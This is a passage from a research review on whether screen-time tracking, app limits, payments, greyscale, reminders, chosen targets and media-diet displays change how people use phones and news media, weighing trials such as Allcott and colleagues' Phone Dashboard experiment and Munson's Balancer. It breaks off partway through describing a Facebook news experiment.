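The difference between the two groups shows only the extra effect of limits, because both groups track their phone use. Suppose that students normally use their phones for 300 minutes a day and that limits cut 30 minutes. If tracking does nothing, the groups average 300 and 270 minutes. If tracking cuts 40 minutes, they average 260 and 230. The difference is 30 minutes in both cases.

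Researchers have good reasons to have the control group use a tracker too. They need logged minutes, and the easiest way to get them is to have everyone switch on the phone's own tracker. Giving the control group a task also makes its members less likely to lose interest and leave. And since most phones now come with a tracker, it is useful to know what limits add to tracking. But it is a mistake to read "the control group did not improve" as a finding that tracking doesn't work.

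A small trial from Norway provides little evidence about the effect of tracking. In *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, Vu and Tagliabue (2025) recruited 22 iPhone users aged 19 to 30 through Facebook and assigned them to two groups by rolling a die. One group opened Screen Time every night for a week and took a screenshot of the total. The other set time limits for distracting apps and scheduled blocked-out hours. The nine people who finished in the tracking group averaged 299 minutes of screen time a day, and the eight who finished in the limits group averaged 328, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.63).

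Even as a test of limits, the trial is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. Individuals varied so much (the standard deviations were 148 and 179 minutes) that a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 140 minutes less with limits to about 200 minutes more.

The effect of tracking can only be judged by comparing the same people's phone use before and during the study. Average use seems to have risen from 279 minutes to 313, but the first figure is an average of 22 people's guesses, while the second is an average of what 17 people read off their phones. According to the University of Bath's *Warnings on the dangers of screen time are ill founded*, a large meta-analysis found that estimates of usage were accurate in only about 5% of studies. The apparent rise could be entirely due to people underestimating their use at the start. Vu and Tagliabue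 also collected the answers anonymously, so they could not match each person's first and second answers, as the statistical test they used for the change requires.

Daily readings are a little more useful because they all come from phones. The tracking group's use changed very little over the seven days, which fits Zimmermann's result. The same pattern could also appear if use dropped immediately on the first day and then stayed level. Many participants had also used Screen Time before the trial, so the record may not have given them new information.

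Phones with the tracker already on keep a few weeks of history, so researchers can avoid the problem by leaving the control group alone until the end of the study and then asking for its figures once.

### A trial that leaves one group alone

An experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, uses this method. Chen (2025), in *Managing Digital Addiction*, registered a four-week trial with a planned 1,800 participants, 1,500 of them students and the rest from an online survey platform. A computer assigns them to three equal groups:

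- The control group receives nothing.
- The no-feedback group predicts each week how many minutes a day it will spend on Douyin in the following week.
- The feedback group makes the same predictions. From the second week it also uploads screenshots of its actual use, sees its earlier prediction again and has to state whether it was too low or too high.

At the end, everyone submits screenshots covering all four weeks.

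The middle group is included because a question can change behaviour by itself, as the experiments on asking people about their intentions showed. Comparing this group with the control group measures the effect of making predictions, while comparing it with the feedback group measures the additional effect of the record. Some ambiguity remains because people in the feedback group also send their figures to researchers every week, and people who report their results to someone tend to make more progress than those who monitor alone.

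The trial will look separately at people who underestimate their Douyin use and people who overestimate it. In an earlier study, about a third of participants guessed too high. People who overestimate will learn that they use Douyin less than they thought, and may relax and watch more. If they do, the average effect across the whole group could be near zero even though the feedback changes behaviour in both directions. The researchers will also record total screen time, in case people leave Douyin for another app.

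The trial was due to end on 1 June 2025, but its registry entry dates from April 2025 and contains no results. If a quarter of participants dropped out, each group would have 450 people. In a simple comparison of two groups, this gives about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.19, the average effect of private monitoring in Harkin and colleagues' review. The trial could easily miss a smaller effect, although adjusting for people's earlier use would make one easier to detect.

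An older registration, *A study on the screen time usage* (Chen, Xiao and Zhang, 2021), covers the related idea that people don't install apps to control their screen time because they underestimate it. The design called for 1,300 participants, some of whom would check their actual use, some would hear about two such apps, and some would do both. It has no untreated group, and the registry entry lists no results either.

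### Telling students how they compare

Results are available for a different kind of feedback, which tells people how their phone use compares with that of their peers. In *Correcting Behavioural Biases in Screen Time Use*, Bhattacharyya (2025) reports an experiment with this feedback at a Swedish university in May 2023. Students looked up their average daily screen time for the previous week on their phones and guessed their rank among the participants, from 1 to 99. Half then received an email with their real rank. A rank of 75, for example, meant that 75% of participants used their phones less. The other half received an email that only thanked them.

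Students overestimated how much time their peers spent on their phones, guessing an average of 284 minutes a day when the real average was 264. Designers can use this mistake, because people who overestimate what is normal will find their own use less normal once they see the real average.

Students who learned their rank used their phones for about 15 minutes (5.7%) less per day than the comparison group. The result is significant only at the 10% level. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from a reduction of about 32 minutes to an increase of about 2. The estimated reduction was about 28 minutes among students whose real rank was higher than they had guessed, and about 6 among the rest. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

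The experiment was well designed in several respects. Participants had no financial reason to cut their use, because the prize, a lottery ticket, depended on accurate reporting. Of the 272 students who entered, 73 dropped out before the second survey, but about equally from both groups. But that survey covered only the week of the email, so the experiment doesn't show whether any effect lasted.

Bhattacharyya's estimate measures the effect of adding a comparison with other people, not the effect of a screen-time report. Students in both groups had to look up their own use to take part, so any effect of doing so cancels out, as it does in a tracking-only trial. The Opower trials could not separate the effect of comparison from that of the rest of the letter. Bhattacharyya's estimate suggests that comparison may have some effect by itself, but Apple's weekly report compares owners only with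 themselves.

Less phone time did not lead to visibly better grades. Bhattacharyya's email, the only randomised element in either study, raised grades by just 0.03 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.08. In Zimmermann (2020), *The Quantification of Mobile Phone Usage*, students who used their phones more had lower grades several months later. Even if phones do harm grades, a cut of 15 minutes a day shortly before exams is probably too small and too late to show up in them.

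### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok tested a usage prompt on its own teenage users, and the result became public by accident. In October 2024 Kentucky's attorney general sued the company, alongside more than a dozen other authorities. The complaint's citations of internal documents were redacted, but so poorly that Kentucky Public Radio recovered the text by copying and pasting it, according to *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024). A judge then sealed the complaint.

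In March 2023, TikTok introduced a default daily limit of 60 minutes for minors. Users can easily bypass it or switch it off, so it works more like a reminder. According to the complaint, as reported in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, TikTok ran an experiment in which the prompts reduced teenagers' average time on the app from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, a fall of 1.4%.

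The complaint alleges that TikTok judged the feature by three measures, the first of which was whether media coverage made the public trust TikTok more. None of the three was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. The company allegedly planned to "revisit the design" if the feature cut use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. An executive allegedly approved it only on condition that it barely affected the company's core metrics. Allyn and colleagues quote a project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," and another employee who said the goal was to contribute to daily user numbers and retention.

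TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He said the company had voluntarily introduced default screen-time limits and other protections for minors, and he criticised news organisations for publishing sealed material.

These are allegations by a litigant with a strong incentive to choose the most damaging lines from a large number of documents. The 1.5-minute figure is harder to take out of context than a chat message, and Haurek's statement did not dispute it. But it comes without a sample size, a duration or a margin of error, and the experiment may have tested a different version of the prompt from the one teenagers now see.

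If the figure is right, it is evidence against the idea that good timing is enough. The prompt appeared while teenagers were using the app and concerned that app alone, so it shared two of the shower meter's advantages. But the meter showed a running total from the first second, whereas the prompt appeared once, after an hour. A shower also has to end, while TikTok plays the next video automatically. The company chose the one-hour threshold, so a teenager who was happy with two hours had no particular reason to accept it as a standard.

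University researchers would have had little chance of detecting such a small effect. Assuming teenagers' daily use has a standard deviation of 100 minutes (Vu and Tagliabue's participants varied more than that), a simple trial would need about 70,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 minutes. Bhattacharyya's confidence interval includes both a reduction of 1.5 minutes and one of 30. Platforms can run trials this large, but most earn more when people stay longer.

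Companies' interests don't always conflict with those of their users. Zimmermann cites a study of online gaming in which curbing excessive play shortened sessions but lengthened subscriptions. The Kentucky complaint describes TikTok as wanting users' loyalty without shortening their sessions. If that description is accurate, TikTok was testing a prompt that it would release only if it barely reduced use, so the 1.5-minute drop is weak evidence of what a prompt designed to reduce use could achieve.

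## Do limits, delays and personal goals work better than reports?

TikTok allegedly planned to revisit its prompt if it proved too effective. Researchers who want a tool to work can go beyond reports and prompts by letting people lock themselves out of an app in advance, making the phone slower or duller to use, or paying people to stay off it.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports the most informative trial of this kind. In spring 2020 the economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The adverts didn't mention phones or social media, so they had no special appeal for people who wanted to cut down their use.

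Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app made for the experiment. It logs which app is on the screen every five seconds and shows the owner daily and weekly totals. The researchers focused on six services that people find especially tempting: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Before the experiment, the average participant spent 333 minutes a day on the phone, 153 of them on these six.

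The researchers then randomly chose 60% of participants to get a feature for limiting their own use. In a separate random draw, they chose 25% of participants and offered them money to use the six services less. Some people therefore got both, and some got neither.

The control group could also see its totals in Phone Dashboard, and spent an average of a minute a day in the app. The experiment therefore measures what limits and payments add to a transparency dashboard. The control group's use stayed fairly steady. Its members kept underestimating their future use, by 6 minutes a day on average, although they saw a reminder of their recent total in each survey just before making a prediction.

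Only 5.6% of participants dropped out after learning which group they were in. They received most of their payment at the end, and the researchers had asked people who might quit to leave before the treatments began.

### A limit with a delayed snooze

The limit feature is a commitment device, which is a restriction that people place in advance on their own later choices. It works as follows:

1. The user sets a daily time limit for any app. Changes take effect the next day, so nobody can raise a limit in the middle of a session.
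2. Phone Dashboard sends a warning five minutes before the limit and another one minute before.
3. At the limit, the app closes.
4. A user who wants to go on can "snooze" the limit by asking for a number of extra minutes, which begin only after a delay.

The researchers randomly varied the delay. It was 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and a fifth version had no snooze at all.

The delay is a form of friction, meaning a small wait or extra step before an action. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) explain that people may regret setting a limit they can never relax and abandon the tool, while a limit they can lift instantly hardly restrains them. With a delay, people can still lift the limit, but the temptation may pass while they wait. Someone deciding now whether to use Instagram in five minutes also feels less tempted than someone who can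 use it at once.

Nobody yet knows how long the delay should be. The effect Allcott and colleagues have published is an average across people who could override a limit immediately, after a wait or not at all. They are comparing the five versions of the limit in a separate paper.

Limits were optional, but 89% of participants with the feature at some point set limits that would have cut their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. About 4% switched the limits off permanently. If everyone had obeyed their limits, use across all apps would have been 53 minutes a day lower than before the experiment. Actual use of the six services fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. The gap arose mostly because participants snoozed their limits.

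The time saved averaged 24 minutes a day in the first six weeks and, by implication, about 20 in the next six. It was still 19 minutes in the final week, nine weeks after a survey last walked people through setting limits, so novelty is unlikely to explain the saving.

However, about half of the saved time went to other apps on the same phone, where people were less likely to have set limits. Use of those apps rose by 12 minutes a day, so total phone use fell by only 10. Participants also estimated that they used the six services about 4 minutes a day more on other devices. That estimate relies on memory and is only marginally significant, but if it is right, total screen time fell by only about 6 minutes a day. People who specifically wanted to use Facebook less still did so.

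Allcott and colleagues used surveys to ask people about their ideal use and encourage them to set limits to match. They expect that the feature would have had a smaller effect without this guidance. They write that most large platforms and phones already offer limits, but that people rarely use them, partly because the settings are hard to find.

Low uptake could make the average effect much smaller. As a rough calculation, if the 89% who set limits account for the whole 22 minutes, they saved about 25 minutes a day each. In YouGov's survey, 17% of people had ever used an app to track or limit their screen time. If only that share used the feature, offering it would save an average of 0.17 × 25 ≈ 4 minutes a day. The effect would be larger if the 17% were unusually motivated.

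### What remained after the payments ended

The payment, by contrast, was a test of whether a temporary cut in use makes later use easier to resist. For three weeks, the researchers paid participants $50 for each hour cut from their average daily use of the six services, up to $150. This works out at $2.50 per hour avoided. Participants learned about the offer three weeks before it began.

Compared with people who had no such offer, the paid group used the six services less by:

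- 5 minutes a day in the three weeks before the payments began
- 56 minutes a day (39%) while the payments lasted
- 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after they ended
- 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that

About a third of the effect remained at first, and about a fifth by the end. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as evidence of habit formation, in which using something today increases the desire for it later. But the same pattern would appear if some people deleted Facebook to earn the money and never reinstalled it. The home energy trials had a similar problem, because they could not show whether households had formed new habits or installed new light bulbs.

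The decline also gives an idea of how strong the habit is. In the economists' model, use in one three-week period adds to a stock of habit, and the stock raises use in the next period. In a simplified form:

habit next period = *ρ* × (habit now + use now)

use = *λ* × habit + everything else

*ρ* (rho) is the share that carries over to the next period, and *λ* (lambda) is the extra use that each unit of habit causes. A cut of 56 minutes lowers the next period's habit by 56*ρ* and its use by 56*λρ*. The observed drop in use was 19 minutes, so *λρ* is about 0.34. The drop in the following period is then 0.34 × (56*ρ* + 19). Setting this equal to the observed 12 minutes gives a *ρ* of about 0.29.

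Habit also magnifies any permanent change. Suppose that limits directly cut use by 22 minutes a day and stay in place. Each period of lower use weakens the habit, which lowers use further, until the total cut settles at:

22 ÷ (1 − 0.34 ÷ (1 − 0.29)) ≈ 42 minutes a day

Using their full model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people spend 48 minutes a day on the six services because of self-control problems, meaning time beyond what they would have chosen in advance. That is 31% of their use before the experiment. Individual estimates vary widely, from under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to over 100 for 13%.

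The 31% figure is an extrapolation, and one result in the experiment fits it poorly. If weaker habits added to the effect of the limits, the time saved should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. People may have gradually lost motivation, which would have hidden the effect of weaker habits.

The evidence that self-control problems exist is stronger than the estimate of their size. People with no such problems would have little reason to restrict themselves, yet most participants did so for months. Participants were also willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks, and 58% would give up at least some money.

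About half of the time saved by the limits went to other apps. Puzzlingly, the payment did not detectably increase the use of other apps, although participants could have switched to them without losing any money. Allcott and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that a limit stops people when they already have the phone in their hand and want something to look at, whereas a payment may discourage them from picking it up.

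In a German experiment, much more of the effect remained. People who cut their phone use by an hour a day for one week were still using their phones 45 minutes a day less four months later, and people who gave up their phones completely for the week were using them 38 minutes a day less (Ruhr University Bochum, 2022). But these figures compare each group with its own earlier use, so they include anything else that changed over the four months.

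### Limits that people treat as an allowance

A limit can also make a high level of use seem acceptable. In research reported by Medical Xpress (2021), Etkin, of Duke University's business school, argues that a maximum implies that anything below it is fine. If the limit is 60 minutes, "45 minutes now might seem pretty good since it's under my limit".

Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes an experiment in which some participants chose a high limit of 3–4 minutes, some chose a low limit of 10–40 seconds, and some had no limit. People with a low limit spent less time than those with no limit. The newsletter advises setting limits well below current use, because people setting a limit usually start from the most time they would be willing to spend.

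This is compatible with the Phone Dashboard result. Participants in that study based their limits on the amount of use they considered ideal, and the app closed when they reached the limit. A generous limit that has no effect once reached is closer to the permission that Etkin describes.

### What the smaller trials add up to

Monge Roffarello and his co-author Luigi De Russis pooled trials of digital self-control tools. Seven studies, with between 15 and 61 participants each, went into the final estimate. The tools reduced time on the targeted device, site or app by *g* = 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.68. (*g* is nearly the same measure as *d*, with a correction for small samples.)

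The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect of a new, similar study would probably fall, runs from 0.03 to 0.91, or from almost nothing to a large effect. It would have been even wider if Monge Roffarello and De Russis had not removed two studies with extreme results.

The average is probably too high. The analysis compared people's use before and during the intervention without a control group, so any return to normal after an unusually heavy week counted as an effect of the tool. When a study tested several versions of a tool, the analysis also included only the most successful one.

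These studies also don't establish whether restrictions work better than information. Whittaker and colleagues' meTime, which only displays recent use, had one of the larger effects, 0.59. UpTime, which can block distracting websites for set periods, had an effect of 0.14 in a study of 15 people. The confidence interval for UpTime runs from −0.58 to 0.85, so the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

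The seven studies lasted 23 days on average. Of the wider set of 43 evaluations that Monge Roffarello and De Russis reviewed, only five lasted more than two months, and all five studied people who already used the tool. Only four of the 43 kept measuring after the researchers removed the tool.

Two of those four logged time spent, and in both it returned to nearly its earlier level. One tested changes to Facebook, such as removing the news feed, for two weeks and then withdrew them for two weeks. The other, *Good Vibrations* by Okeke, Sobolev and colleagues, made people's phones vibrate gently every five seconds once they passed a daily limit on Facebook, until they left. The trial had 50 participants, including a control group. Those outside the control group had the vibrations for one week, and their use recovered the week after. Use returned faster than in the Phone Dashboard experiment,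 where some of the payment's effect lasted at least six weeks.

### Pauses, grey screens and reminders

Phone Dashboard acts when people have used up their time. An app called one sec acts earlier, with a short breathing pause and a question before a chosen app opens. The user can then continue. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026) cites a field study in which one sec significantly reduced Instagram use and increased people's sense of control, without much frustration. The study compared participants with themselves rather than with a separate control group.

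A registered trial, *Mindless Entry or Timeless Engagement?*, is designed to compare interventions before an app opens with interventions afterwards. It assigns new users of one sec to a control group or to one of three treatments for four weeks. The researchers also plan to measure drop-out and any shift to other apps. People who have just installed one sec have already decided to cut down, which complicates the trial.

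Switching the screen to greyscale makes the phone less attractive without adding a delay or requiring a decision. According to the conference paper on Zimmermann and Sobolev's trial, greyscale reduced logged screen time immediately and significantly compared with tracking alone, while self-imposed time limits produced a smaller, more gradual reduction. Students who only tracked their use did not reduce it. Neither greyscale nor time limits had an immediate effect on well-being or academic performance.

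In a second greyscale study, *Is life brighter when your phone is not?* (2024), 84 people used their phones about 20 minutes less per day over one week but unlocked them as often as before. This suggests a grey screen shortens each visit without weakening the habit of reaching for the phone.

Greyscale may have done better because people have to switch it on only once, whereas with a limit they have to decide again whether to stop each time it runs out. The limits built into phones are also easy to lift. In the Norwegian trial by Vu and Tagliabue, which relied on the iPhone's own features, participants began to return to their old pattern of use after a few days.

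Wellspent, an iPhone app, lets users choose which apps they find problematic and how long a session may last, for example ten minutes. When a session runs over, a full-screen message shows the time spent and suggests an activity the user picked beforehand. The user can leave the app or dismiss the message and carry on. If they carry on, the message returns a few minutes later.

The Wellspent trial randomly assigned 70 people either to use the Wellspent app or to carry on as usual. After a week without reminders, the app group received them for a week and could then choose to keep them for another. Of the 32 people still in the group, 25 did. People left the app they were using within a minute after 33% of reminders in the first week of reminders and 34% in the second. This shows no sign of habituation, although two weeks is too short to rule it out. The group received more than 19,500 reminders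 in the first of those weeks, or about 80 per person per day. A software fault may have inflated this number, because some participants complained that reminders reappeared straight after they dismissed them.

Use of the most problematic app fell from 77 to 46 minutes a day in the Wellspent group and rose from 59 to 63 in the comparison group. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that Wellspent reduced use by 29 minutes a day. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because the Wellspent group happened to start 18 minutes above the comparison group, and groups that start high by chance tend to drift down. In the last week, the Wellspent group's use was 17 minutes a day lower than the comparison group's.

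The trial has other weaknesses. Only 45 participants had usable screen-time data, and 26% of the original 70 had dropped out by the third week. The researchers tracked one app per person, so participants may have shifted their time to another app. The main outcome, a questionnaire about problematic social media use, showed no significant effect. One of the researchers had co-founded the company that makes Wellspent, and another worked there as a student during the trial.

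Choosing an alternative activity in advance resembles the if-then plans that did well in Enkmann's count. But the trial tested Wellspent's features together, so participants may have responded only to the interruption.

### Choosing one's own target

Telling people to use their phones less may work better if they decide how much less. Sachdeva, Somasundaram and Sharma (2026), in *Self-selected goals outperform assigned goals in reducing mobile phone usage*, tested this with 149 volunteers. ScienceAlert gives the size of the groups:

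- 55 people chose to cut their daily phone use by 10%, 20% or 30%.
- 62 people received a target of 14%.
- 32 people had no target.

*The Power of Autonomy* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the first group's average target was 14%. To produce that average, at least 60% of the group must have chosen the easiest option. People in both groups with targets earned the same small reward for each day they met their target, and the phones logged everyone's use automatically.

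Over the 35 days, people who chose their own target cut their use by 49 minutes a day, compared with 23 minutes for those who were given one. They also met their targets 11 percentage points more often. Use rose by 11 minutes a day in the group without a target, although the researchers monitored that group too, so the reductions relative to it were 60 and 34 minutes a day.

The advantage of choosing mostly disappeared when the rewards stopped. Over the next 28 days, the two groups used their phones 16 and 11 minutes a day less than at the start, while the group without a target used them 2 minutes more. The gap between the two methods shrank from 26 minutes a day to 5.

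So 30% of the effect remained in one group and 38% in the other, compared with 34% in the first three weeks after the Phone Dashboard payments ended. These figures are surprisingly similar, given that the Phone Dashboard experiment paid Americans by the hour for avoiding six services, while the other experiment rewarded different volunteers for meeting a daily target. The similarity may be partly luck, since the groups in the other experiment were small. But as a rough guide, about a third of a paid reduction seems to last for the first month.

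The researchers measured total phone use, so people could not meet their targets by switching to another app, though they could have switched to a laptop. The study provides little evidence about mental health, because only 93 people completed the questionnaires and the differences between the two groups with targets were not significant.

The trial also can't show that a target works without money, since everyone who had a target was also offered a reward. Asking phone owners to pick a target without paying them for meeting it would probably have a smaller effect.

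### Effects side by side

The minutes in this table are daily averages relative to a group without the intervention. They are not strictly comparable, because some cover one app, some six services and some the whole phone.

| Mechanism | Could people override it? | Effect while in place | Duration | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily app limits with a snooze (Allcott and colleagues) | Mostly yes, at once or after 2–20 minutes | 22 minutes less on six services, but 12 more on other apps | 12 weeks | 19 minutes in the final week, with limits still available |
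| Payment for less use (Allcott and colleagues) | Yes, by forgoing the money | 56 minutes less on six services | 3 weeks | 19 minutes in the next three weeks, then 12 |
| Greyscale (Zimmermann and Sobolev) | Yes, in the phone's settings | Immediate fall, larger than with time limits | 3 weeks | No figure after removal |
| Vibrations past a Facebook limit (Okeke and colleagues) | Yes, by ignoring them | Less time on Facebook | 1 week | Use nearly back to its earlier level a week after removal |
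| Full-screen reminders (Wellspent trial) | Yes, by dismissing them | 17–29 minutes less on one app | 2 weeks | Not measured after removal |
| Self-chosen target with rewards (Sachdeva and colleagues) | Yes, by forgoing the reward | 60 minutes less on the phone | 35 days | 18 minutes in the next 28 days |
| Assigned target with rewards (Sachdeva and colleagues) | Yes, by forgoing the reward | 34 minutes less on the phone | 35 days | 13 minutes in the next 28 days |

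## Do people change what they read or watch when shown their own media diet?

Limits and payments reduce the time people spend online. A media-diet display is meant for people who are content with how long they spend but unhappy with what they read or watch. It might show that nine in ten of the news articles someone read last month came from liberal sites, or that a third of the videos they watched were about gaming.

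Changing the mix of what people read or watch is a different task from cutting the time they spend. Someone who wants to use a phone less can put it down. To change the mix, people have to decide what the right one would be and then find something else to read or watch. They may enjoy the substitute less, especially if it is political writing they disagree with. But they don't have to give anything up. A person who reads 90 articles from liberal sites and 10 from conservative ones can raise the conservative share from 10% to 18% by adding ten conservative articles. Where an algorithm picks the next item, people control only part of the mix.

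### A figure on a tightrope

Munson, Lee and Resnick (2013) tested a display of this kind, called Balancer, in *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget*. In their first attempt, in autumn 2011, 178 people installed a browser extension that recorded which news stories they opened from Digg and Reddit, two sites where users vote on links. The median participant opened 0.4 stories a day, and the attempt failed because only six people had read enough after three months to complete the study. The others may have skimmed the summaries without opening the stories, or found their political news elsewhere.

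For the second version, the researchers counted visits to a long list of news and opinion sites. They scored each site from −1 (most conservative) to 1 (most liberal) by combining existing ratings, some based on Digg users' votes. Fox News scored −0.77, CNN −0.01 and the liberal site Think Progress 0.89. Each visit received its site's overall score, so a conservative column in a liberal newspaper counted as liberal reading.

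Balancer averaged the scores of a user's visits and put the result on a scale from 1 to 11, with 6 as neutral. A small browser icon showed the current week's score, which reset each Sunday, as a person on a tightrope who came closer to falling as the user's reading became more one-sided. Users with a score below 5 or above 7 also received suggestions for neutral or opposing sites.

The image of a walker about to fall implies that people ought to read more evenly, a kind of message psychologists call an injunctive norm. A plain bar chart would have shown people how one-sided their reading was without implying that anything was wrong with it. Munson and colleagues thought the walker might work better than a chart, but the second study did not compare the two.

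By November 2012, 990 people had installed the extension and filled in a questionnaire. About three-quarters were men, and on average they leaned liberal. The control group went through the same steps but saw only a countdown of the 28 days until their feedback would begin. The extension also collected browsing history from before installation, so the researchers could compare each person's reading in the 28 days before and after. In the table, a lower score means a shift towards conservative sites.

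| Reading before installation | Change without feedback | Change with feedback | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly liberal | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.015 |
| Balanced | +0.16 | −0.02 | −0.18 | 0.22 |
| Mostly conservative | +0.83 | +0.99 | +0.16 | 0.67 |

Only the result for mostly liberal readers, by far the largest group, is statistically significant. The difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, almost the same as the average effect of private monitoring in Harkin and colleagues' review.

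The median reader in this group made 187 visits to listed sites every four weeks and had a score of 7.30, which is 1.30 above neutral. Twenty more visits to neutral sites would reduce that distance to:

187 × 1.30 ÷ (187 + 20) ≈ 1.17

The observed change of 0.13 is about what four more visits to a strongly conservative site would produce. Per week, that amounts to five more visits to neutral sites or one more to an opposing site.

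Munson and colleagues summarise their result as 1 to 2 extra visits a week to opposing sites, or 5 to 10 to centrist ones. The upper figures come from the mostly conservative readers. There were probably about 40 of them, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The study needed a control group because these readers' scores moved by 0.83 even without feedback. People whose reading is unusually one-sided in one month perhaps tend to drift back in the next.

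Most people who saw the tightrope-walker icon barely changed their reading, while a few changed it a lot. Personality, ideology, age and gender did not predict who responded. The icon stayed in the browser for the whole 28 days, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts after the icon is removed. The experiment also counted a visit to Fox News even if the user opened the page only to balance the icon.

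### Finding yourself on a map of Twitter

Gillani, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *Me, My Echo Chamber, and I*, showed people their political surroundings on Twitter once, rather than giving them a running record. Their web application, Social Mirror, displayed about 900 politically active Twitter accounts as dots in a network, with accounts that shared many connections placed close together. Users guessed which dot was theirs, then saw their real position and a score from 0 to 1 for how politically mixed their connections were.

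The researchers invited 1,273 people, and 93 took part. A computer randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

- 32 people saw the network in grey.
- 26 people saw it with right-leaning accounts in red and left-leaning ones in blue.
- 35 people saw the coloured network and up to five suggested accounts that would raise their score.

Seeing the colours seems to have made people agree more strongly that most of their political connections shared their views. On a five-point scale, their agreement rose by 0.42 points more than that of people who saw the grey network (*p* = 0.08). Compared with the group that saw only the colours, people who also received suggestions shifted 0.71 points towards disagreeing. They also became slightly less willing to talk to someone with opposing views.

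Gillani and colleagues compared participants with 81 similar users whom the researchers had never contacted. Over the next three weeks, none of the three groups differed detectably from those users in the political mix of the accounts they followed. Small differences appeared only among the 53 participants who completed both surveys. Compared with the group shown the grey version, the group with suggestions followed a more varied mix after one week (by 0.002 on the researchers' diversity measure), and the group with colours alone followed a less varied mix after three weeks (by 0.004).

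Gillani and colleagues see a disconnect between belief and action, since people who became more convinced that they lived in an echo chamber ended up with less varied connections. They suggest that admitting to the imbalance may have felt like dealing with it, which resembles Zimmermann's explanation of why people like trackers that don't change their phone use. But the shifts are too small to support much of a theory. For someone who follows 700 accounts, a change of 0.004 is roughly one or two accounts. The researchers also tested several outcomes over several weeks, so a few results near *p* = 0.05 would probably occur by chance.

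The links participants shared did not change either. But a typical session lasted less than six minutes, and a display people see every day might have a larger effect.

### Comparison with other readers

In *Breaking Political Filter Bubbles via Social Comparison*, Eslami, Soliman and Karahalios (2024) expected people to respond more strongly to a comparison with others than to a record of their own reading. Their tool, BubbleBreaker, showed the lean of each political tweet in a person's feed. Next to it, a globe icon showed the average lean of the top 20 Twitter search results on the same topic, which stood for what everyone else was reading.

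Before using the tool, seven of the nine participants either did not want to change how much opposing content they read or did not care. Afterwards, five wanted to change. Eslami and colleagues conclude that social comparison can have a great impact on reading behaviour, but they mostly recorded what people said to a researcher in a single interview. They had no comparison group and did not follow anyone's later reading.

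The interviews also suggest that comparison may not lead people towards balance. Participants were pleased when the globe was on their own side and angry or dismayed when it was not. One felt that an opposing majority was a reason to act, for example by tweeting more from their own side.

In *HearHere*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 94 people use a news site for three days. The site labelled each article's political stance and placed users' comments on a map between liberal and conservative ones. In questionnaires, participants on average came to value diverse news more, but those with strong political views and a high interest in politics came to value it less. These answers describe attitudes, and people can value diverse news more without reading more of it.

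### Replaying years of YouTube

Several recent tools use the personal data that people can download from platforms. *Algorithmic Mirror* (Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues, 2025) mapped the YouTube histories of 14 people, typically 20,000 to 40,000 videos each. Each dot on the map is a video, and videos on similar topics sit close together. Colours distinguish videos that people watched after a search from the rest, and a slider shows how their interests changed over the years.

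Twelve of the 14 participants said the map helped them consider whether their viewing matched their goals and interests. One compared watching YouTube to eating junk food without a mirror, and said, "I might decide to cut down on the junk." However, each session lasted only an hour, and a researcher was there to prompt reflection. Kondo and colleagues could not track what participants did afterwards.

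Another participant wondered whether the map had changed because of their own choices or because of the algorithm. Viewing history alone isn't enough to tell, although the colours for searched videos help a little. Someone who dislikes what the map shows may not know whether it results from their own taste or YouTube's recommendations.

In *EmoTrack*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bristol (Zhang, 2024), 13 students noted how they felt before and after watching YouTube for a week and uploaded their viewing histories. An app charted how many videos they had watched and listed the categories that went with better or worse moods. Most of the eight students interviewed spoke of watching less or being choosier.

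One interviewee went further. By her own account, she deleted YouTube from her phone and planned to watch only necessary videos on a laptop, which takes less continued attention than keeping a resolution to be choosier. The uploaded files covered each student's whole YouTube history, so Zhang could have compared viewing before and during the study, but the dissertation analyses only the test week. Half of the interviewees kept forgetting to record their mood, and several found the downloads and uploads tedious.

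Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, built Know Your Data, a browser extension that makes it easier for people to download their data from TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. It requests the files and displays them as charts, as raw data or with explanations of each field. The researchers surveyed people about what they wanted to know and which ways of presenting the data were clearest. They did not test whether seeing the data changed what people watched.

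Their audit of the files shows how incomplete such a display can be. YouTube supplied a user's entire viewing history, TikTok about six months and Instagram at most two weeks. None of the three included the time a person spent on the platform each day. Demand for the data may also be low. Of 400 people surveyed in four European countries, 72% knew they had a legal right to their data, but only 29% had ever requested it, some because a research study had asked them to.

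### Experiments that tracked later choices

The best recent evidence on actual behaviour comes from *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2026), which reports a five-week experiment observing the news pages followed by more than 3,000 American Facebook users. At the start, participants followed pages that were more partisan and less reliable than they said they wanted. They judged the pages' political lean fairly accurately, but their reliability less accurately.

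The researchers randomly assigned participants to five main groups:

- The control group received nothing.
- The information group received personalised information about the reliability of news pages.
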